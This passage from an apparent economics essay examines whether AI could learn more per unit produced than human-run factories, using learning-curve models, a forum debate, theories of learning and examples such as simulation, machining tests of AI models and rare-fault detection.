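where *a* is the rate without any delay. Take the initial doubling time of one year, which makes *a* 0.69, and a delay of six months. Output then doubles in about 16 months instead of 12. If learning makes machines ten times cheaper, *a* rises tenfold and the doubling time would be five weeks without a delay, but with the delay it is 3.7 months. Lower costs alone therefore can't make growth run away. Construction would have to become faster too, as shipbuilding did at Calship.

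## Whether AI could learn more from each unit produced

Estimates of how fast an AI-run industry could grow use learning rates from factories run by people. This implies that AI would have to make as many units as people did to halve a cost, even if it made them sooner. That may be too pessimistic, because cumulative output is only a proxy for what a producer has learned, and a producer that learns more from each unit needs fewer units to reduce costs by the same amount.

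AI could do better than people in two ways. It could lower the whole learning curve once without changing its slope, or it could raise the learning rate, so that each later doubling of cumulative output cuts unit cost by a larger percentage.

### A lower curve or a steeper one

Suppose AI learns ten times as much as people do from each unit. On an 80 percent curve, unit *x* then costs what unit 10*x* would otherwise have cost:

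a · (10x)^b = 10^b · a · x^b

The factor 10^b is 0.48, so cost is about 52 percent lower beyond the earliest units. The exponent *b* stays the same, so each doubling of cumulative output still cuts cost by 20 percent. The first unit gains nothing, because there is no earlier unit to learn from. The saving is 42 percent on the second unit and 51 percent by the tenth.

The table compares this with a learning rate of 30 percent instead of 20, for the plant in the earlier examples.

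| Airplane | Hours, 80 percent curve | Hours, learning ten times as much per unit | Hours, 70 percent curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 47,700 | 22,700 | 30,600 |
| 100th | 22,700 | 10,800 | 9,400 |
| 1,000th | 10,800 | 5,200 | 2,900 |
| 10,000th | 5,200 | 2,500 | 900 |

The steeper curve gives the lower cost from about the 47th airplane, and its advantage keeps growing. But the early saving can matter more for the growth of a whole industry. If output initially doubles in a year, an 80 percent curve leads to runaway growth after 4.5 years. Cutting cost by 52 percent from the start shortens that to 2.1 years, while steepening the curve to 70 percent shortens it only to 2.8.

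It would be hard to tell from production records whether AI had learned more from each unit or made the learning curve permanently steeper. Suppose people build the first 100 airplanes and AI, learning ten times as much from each new one, builds the rest. Hours per airplane fall by 54 percent over the next doubling of output, 28 percent over the second and 23 percent over the third, and the decline then settles near 20 percent per doubling. Anyone who had data from only the first few doublings would think that AI had made the curve permanently steeper.

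### Ten-year-olds and rope bridges

Davidson and Hadshar assumed that robot output must double one to five times to halve the cost of a robot. A commenter under their Forethought post on the industrial explosion argued for a steeper curve. Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, should need fewer doublings, in the commenter's view, because it would need fewer experiments and less hands-on practice.

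One author replied that AI might well learn ten times as much per unit, but only as a one-time gain. If people needed 100 billion robots to reach a doubling time of one month, superintelligence would need 10 billion and then continue along the same curve. The figure of ten was a guess, and nobody in the exchange had data on it.

The commenter then imagined wealthy parents paying a group of mediocre ten-year-olds to build robots. If ability only shifts the learning curve, the children should match Tesla's robots in quality and price once they have made ten times as many as Tesla, which is hard to believe. The author agreed that the children would more likely stop improving while their robots still didn't work or were very expensive. Human engineers might also stop improving, at a lower cost than the children but a higher cost than AI could reach.

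A plateau of this kind could matter more than the learning rate. Suppose human-run plants get down to 5,000 hours per airplane at about the 11,000th and can never go lower. If AI follows the same curve without that floor, its millionth airplane takes about 1,200 hours, less than a quarter of the human minimum.

The author's main objection to a permanently steeper curve was that AI's advantage per unit would have to keep growing, for no clear reason. By its 100th airplane, AI on a 70 percent curve would have learned as much as people on an 80 percent curve learn from about 1,600 airplanes, or 16 times as much per airplane. The ratio would be about 250 by the 10,000th airplane and about 3,900 by the millionth.

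The commenter replied that extreme ratios occur whenever engineers get something right on the first attempt. Ancient builders might have needed a thousand failures to build a rope bridge that holds 100 people, while modern engineers can do it on their first try because they know the physics and can measure precisely. The author conceded that new methods of developing technology might give superintelligence an advantage of 10,000 to 1. This advantage could come all at once, or gradually enough to resemble a steeper learning curve.

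The bridge illustrates needing fewer trials, but not a steeper learning curve. Engineers who get a bridge right the first time have little left to improve, so their later bridges will show a learning rate near zero. Thorough preparation flattens an aircraft plant's curve in the same way. If AI foresaw most production problems, both its costs and its measured learning rate might well be lower than people's.

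The commenter also bet that car companies' learning curves have different slopes. The author agreed that slopes could differ for a while, but expected them to converge as output grew by several factors of ten. Differences between companies would not settle whether AI could learn more from each unit, because preparation and product changes also affect the slope.

### What theories of the curve predict

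There are several theories of why learning curves have the shape they do, and each can be used to work out what a faster learner would change.

John Muth proposed in 1986 that a factory's staff lower costs by searching at random for new techniques, according to *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016). McNerney and colleagues solve a simple version. At each attempt, the staff try a technique whose cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and keep it if it beats the best so far. After *t* attempts the expected cost is

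c(t) = 1/(1 + t)

When the cost is 0.1, one attempt in ten succeeds, and a success halves the cost on average. At 0.05, one in twenty succeeds, so each halving takes about twice as many attempts as the one before. The curve is therefore a power law. A learner that makes ten attempts for every one people make soon has a tenth of their cost, but its learning rate is the same 50 percent per doubling.

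Choosing better attempts would reduce cost more than making more of them. Suppose AI can reject bad ideas so reliably that half its attempts succeed, however low the cost already is, and that each success halves the cost. Cost then falls by 25 percent per attempt on average. After 20 attempts it is 0.3 percent of its starting value, compared with 5 percent for blind search. A cost that falls by a constant percentage per attempt eventually falls faster than any power law. The decline can't continue at that rate, because real products have a minimum cost and large improvements run out.

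In McNerney and colleagues' own model of linked parts, making more attempts per unit also lowers the curve without changing its slope. AI could raise the learning rate by redesigning the product so that fewer parts depend on one another. In the simplest case, if each change affected two parts instead of three, cost would fall by 29 percent with each doubling of cumulative output instead of 21 percent.

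The curve could also become steeper if attempts grew faster than cumulative output, because the model is based on attempts while a learning curve is based on units produced. If AI makes a fixed number of attempts per unit, attempts grow in proportion to cumulative output. But if attempts grew with the square of cumulative output, each doubling of output would bring four times as many attempts, and a learning rate of 21 percent would become 37 percent. That could happen if an expanding industry put more and more computing into research. The extra gain would then come from research, not from learning by doing. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* also points out that search models of this kind leave out the exchange between science and technology, so they can't predict how a scientific discovery would change the curve.

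A different theory treats learning as the gradual estimation of an unknown best setting. Jovanovic and Nyarko (1995), in *A Bayesian Learning Model Fitted to a Variety of Empirical Learning Curves*, imagine a manager who must choose, for example, the speed of a production line. The best speed varies from run to run around an average that the manager doesn't know, and each run gives one more clue to that average. Efficiency falls with the square of the error. For work that consists of *N* such tasks, expected efficiency after *τ* runs is

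A · (1 − v − σ²)^N, where v = s²σ² / (σ² + τ·s²)

Here *A* is the efficiency with perfect settings, *s*² measures the manager's initial uncertainty, σ² measures the random variation between runs, and *v* is the uncertainty that remains. As *v* shrinks to zero, efficiency approaches a ceiling that depends on σ².

With ten tasks, *s*² of 0.2 and σ² of 0.05, efficiency starts at 6 percent of *A* and can never exceed 60 percent. A learner that gets ten times as much information from each run is 46 percent more efficient than an ordinary one after the first run, 5 percent more after the tenth and half a percent more after the hundredth. In this model, a faster learner reaches the same ceiling sooner, but its lead doesn't last and its curve is no steeper.

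The ceiling exists because the manager has to choose a setting before knowing how the next run will differ. AI might remove some of that uncertainty by testing each batch of material before the manager chooses. If it could predict half of the variation between runs, the ceiling would rise permanently from 60 to 78 percent.

The simple version of the model also predicts faster learning than people achieve in some kinds of work. Jovanovic and Nyarko fitted it to the success rates of doctors learning to widen narrowed heart arteries, using about 3,100 operations at 105 clinical centers. The doctors kept improving past the point where the model predicted they would stop. A version that added a more complex set of tasks fitted much better.

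Novikov derives the power law from rare situations. If the *k*-th most common situation occurs with a frequency proportional to 1/k^(1+β), the share of work that the learner has not yet mastered falls with the number of situations met, *D*, as

D^(−β/(1+β))

With β at 0.5, the exponent is −1/3, close to an 80 percent curve. The exponent depends on the work, not the learner. If people must encounter a situation about ten times to master it and AI needs to encounter it only once, AI's remaining errors are 54 percent lower, but the slope is the same. If people already master most situations at the first encounter, AI gains nothing in this way.

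Novikov notes one exception, a learner that improves exponentially because it can choose trials that each remove a fixed share of the remaining uncertainty. Novikov also notes that the model leaves out generalization, which means applying a lesson from one situation to others. If each lesson covered ten situations of similar frequency instead of one, the same mathematics would give another fall of 54 percent and the same slope. The curve would steepen only if lessons became broader with experience. That is conceivable for AI, but none of these theories gives a reason to expect it.

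On all these accounts, an AI that learned as people do but ten times faster would lower the curve or reach its floor sooner. Changing the slope lastingly would require better-chosen trials, simpler designs or research that grows faster than output.

### Does learning need contact with the world?

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that AI can't become good at most things inside a data center, however fast it learns. The essay is deliberately provocative, but its argument is clear:

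1. Getting good at most tasks takes practice.
2. AI companies lack the data for that practice, because people have written descriptions of most tasks but no record of the steps.
3. Learning more from each example doesn't help if there are no examples.
4. Simulation can't replace them. An isolated AI can't check whether a simulated skill works in reality, and some facts, such as what buyers will prefer, don't exist until people act.

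AI would therefore have to learn through slow and expensive contact with the real world, which Reed says must happen "in serial time", one step after another. Reed warns about tests that stand in for reality, citing a programming benchmark where human maintainers would have rejected almost half of the solutions that automated graders accepted.

The third step is right, and it applies to factories. Learning ten times as much from each unit doesn't help before any unit has been made, so the first unit in the calculation above gains no saving. At a particular melt shop, for instance, no records contained the best furnace settings until the staff found them. Jovanovic and Nyarko similarly argue that a manual can explain some features of a technology, but the best decision also depends on the particular materials, workspace and product, which the producer has to learn about on site.

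The part about buyers matters less here, because whether a bolt fits doesn't depend on anyone's preferences, and a company can check the fit before it sells anything. Reed's claim about serial time is the weakest for manufacturing. The argument shows that AI needs contact with the world, but not that this must happen one trial at a time or at a human pace. Reed also allows that an AI company could recreate parts of the economy, for example by building factories and having workers wear cameras and motion sensors, and an AI-run industry would have plenty of factories to learn from.

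### How far simulation can replace trials

Simulation lets AI make attempts without producing units. Suppose AI tests 99 ideas in software for each one it tries in the factory, and the software is always right. In the model with three linked parts, a hundredfold increase in attempts lowers cost by 78 percent. If the software can represent only the causes of half the cost, the other half does not change and the total falls by 39 percent. The main limit on the saving is what the software leaves out, and running it faster helps little. Boeing's computer model of the 787, for example, was wrong about the strength of the wing joint.

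An early test of AI on machining shows which kinds of know-how might not need physical trials. In the spring of 2025, an AI researcher who had machined prototype parts for rocket engines asked leading models to plan how to make a thin brass part with a lathe and a milling machine. Most models could not describe the part correctly from a picture. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro identified most of the part's features in about a quarter of its attempts, but its plans would have failed. In one plan, the clamp covered the place where the drill had to go. The model also did not account for how such a thin part would bend or vibrate under the cutting tool.

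OpenAI's o3, released a few weeks later, identified the part's features more accurately and flagged the danger of vibration. But its plan called for clamping 2.2 inches of the part inside a holder and then trimming the part to 2.0 inches long, which is impossible. This test of one part, judged by one person, was weak evidence even then. By late 2026 all these models are several generations old, so it reveals little about what current models can do.

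The kinds of mistake are more informative than the scores. A program that checks geometry would catch the blocked drill and the buried end without anyone cutting metal. Vibration is harder to check for because it depends on the stiffness of the part, tool and machine together. The textbook remedy, supporting the far end, can make a part this thin bow. An experienced machinist might instead start with a bar four times as thick and cut it to the final diameter in a single deep pass, contrary to the usual guidelines. AI could learn that technique from one machinist or a few test cuts, without a long production run.

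The researcher added that software can simulate most cutting operations accurately, while many other manufacturing processes have no good simulation. Engineers who commented on the test attributed the difficulty to physics, because a simulation has to approximate and small errors can grow quickly in a complex system.

### Measuring every unit

A factory usually records only a little of what happens in it. Software at the car plant traced each fault to a station, but AI could also compare every fault with the temperature, material and tool wear at the time.

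Better measurement can lower costs without any extra output, and it may be the most dependable way to learn more from each unit. For example, it could have revealed the gaps in the 787's fuselage on the first few airplanes. That hardly requires AI, but AI would make it cheaper to measure everything and look at the results.

Some information is still hard to capture. A machinist's finger can feel a step of a thousandth of an inch that a video would not show, so a plant would need touch sensors as well as cameras. Even perfect records can't reveal the effect of something that never varies. A plant that always cures its paint at the same temperature would have to try other temperatures to learn how they affect the paint.

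### Many trials at once

Running trials in parallel saves time but usually uses more units. Suppose engineers want to know which of 1,000 speed settings is the fastest that won't break a tool, and each trial takes a day. If they test one setting at a time and halve the range after each result, they need about 10 trials and 10 days. With 31 machines they can finish in 2 days, but they need up to 62 trials. To finish in a single day, they would have to test every setting on its own machine.

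The choices that maximize learning per unit can be the opposite of those that maximize learning per day. An AI-run industry with many cheap machines would probably accept wasting some units to learn faster, but a company building power plants or ships could not, because each trial is so expensive.

Random search of the kind Muth described can run in parallel without loss, since no attempt depends on the one before. In a cleverer search, each trial depends more on earlier results. Reed's point about serial time therefore partly applies to the most efficient learners, though even they can often replace ten rounds of trials with two.

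### Copying a skill to every machine

Once one AI system has learned a task, its owner can copy the skill to every compatible machine. Ten human-run plants that learn nothing from one another each have a tenth of their combined experience. If they shared everything, their costs would fall by 52 percent on an 80 percent curve, the same saving as learning ten times as much from each unit. The savings from sharing and from learning more per unit therefore partly overlap. An industry's experience curve also includes some of the learning that plants already share.

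Productivity gaps among today's workers and among today's firms give a rough idea of what copying the best could achieve. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that AI direction could double output by bringing ordinary workers closer to the best, and triple it by running organizations as well as the top firms do. Together these would raise output sixfold before anyone learned anything new. The tripling looks too high next to the 50 percent advantage that Binder cites for plants at the 90th percentile.

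Luck accounts for part of such differences. Jovanovic and Nyarko show that managers who start out identical can end up with very different efficiency only because their early runs gave them different clues. Plants run by copies of one AI could avoid this by pooling their clues. The copies also wouldn't retire or change jobs, which would remove one of the main causes of organizational forgetting.

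Copying a method works only as far as the machines and materials are alike. A robot with worn joints, for instance, may need a slightly different movement. Copying also spreads mistakes. If ten plants each work out their own way to tighten a bolt, one bad method affects a tenth of the output, but if all ten copy that method, it affects all of it.

### Automated laboratories

An automated laboratory combines several of these methods. Robots prepare and measure samples, and software uses each result to choose the next trial. Running day and night instead of for one shift would triple the number of trials, and choosing them well could reduce the number needed. These laboratories suit problems where a small sample gives a clear answer within hours, such as finding the recipe for a coating or an alloy.

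The best precedent in the production records is the chemical company that Sinclair and colleagues studied, where costs fell mainly because of research. More and faster research might have produced those savings sooner without any increase in output. But a process that works in a flask can behave differently in a large tank, where heat escapes more slowly and ingredients mix less evenly. The company would still have to test it at full scale, though perhaps only a few times. For a product like an airplane, laboratory research can replace less of the learning that comes from production.

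### Waiting for faults to appear

Some trials take a fixed amount of time, no matter how clever the learner is. Jovanovic and Nyarko give the example of a farmer, who gets one piece of information per crop and grows at most two or three crops a year. Planting ten fields at once can reveal more than planting one, but they all ripen in the same season. Factories also have to wait for materials to cure or for a furnace lining to wear out.

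Finding rare faults requires many machines rather than a long time. If a fault affects one machine in 10,000, there is only about a 10 percent chance that any of the first 1,000 will have it, and it takes about 30,000 machines to raise that chance to 95 percent. Sharing records among plants helps because the 30,000 machines don't all have to come from one plant. Engineers can also provoke some faults by testing machines under extreme loads or heat, but first they have to guess what might go wrong.

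Faults that appear only after long use are the most dangerous for an industry that grows quickly. If a joint cracks after five years and the industry doubles its stock of machines every year, the stock will be 32 times as large when the first joints crack, and about 97 percent of the machines will be newer ones with the same joint. Loading a joint repeatedly on a test rig, day and night, may reveal the crack within months. Accelerated tests are less reliable for corrosion or aging plastic, because the extra heat used to speed up these processes can also cause damage that would never occur in normal use.
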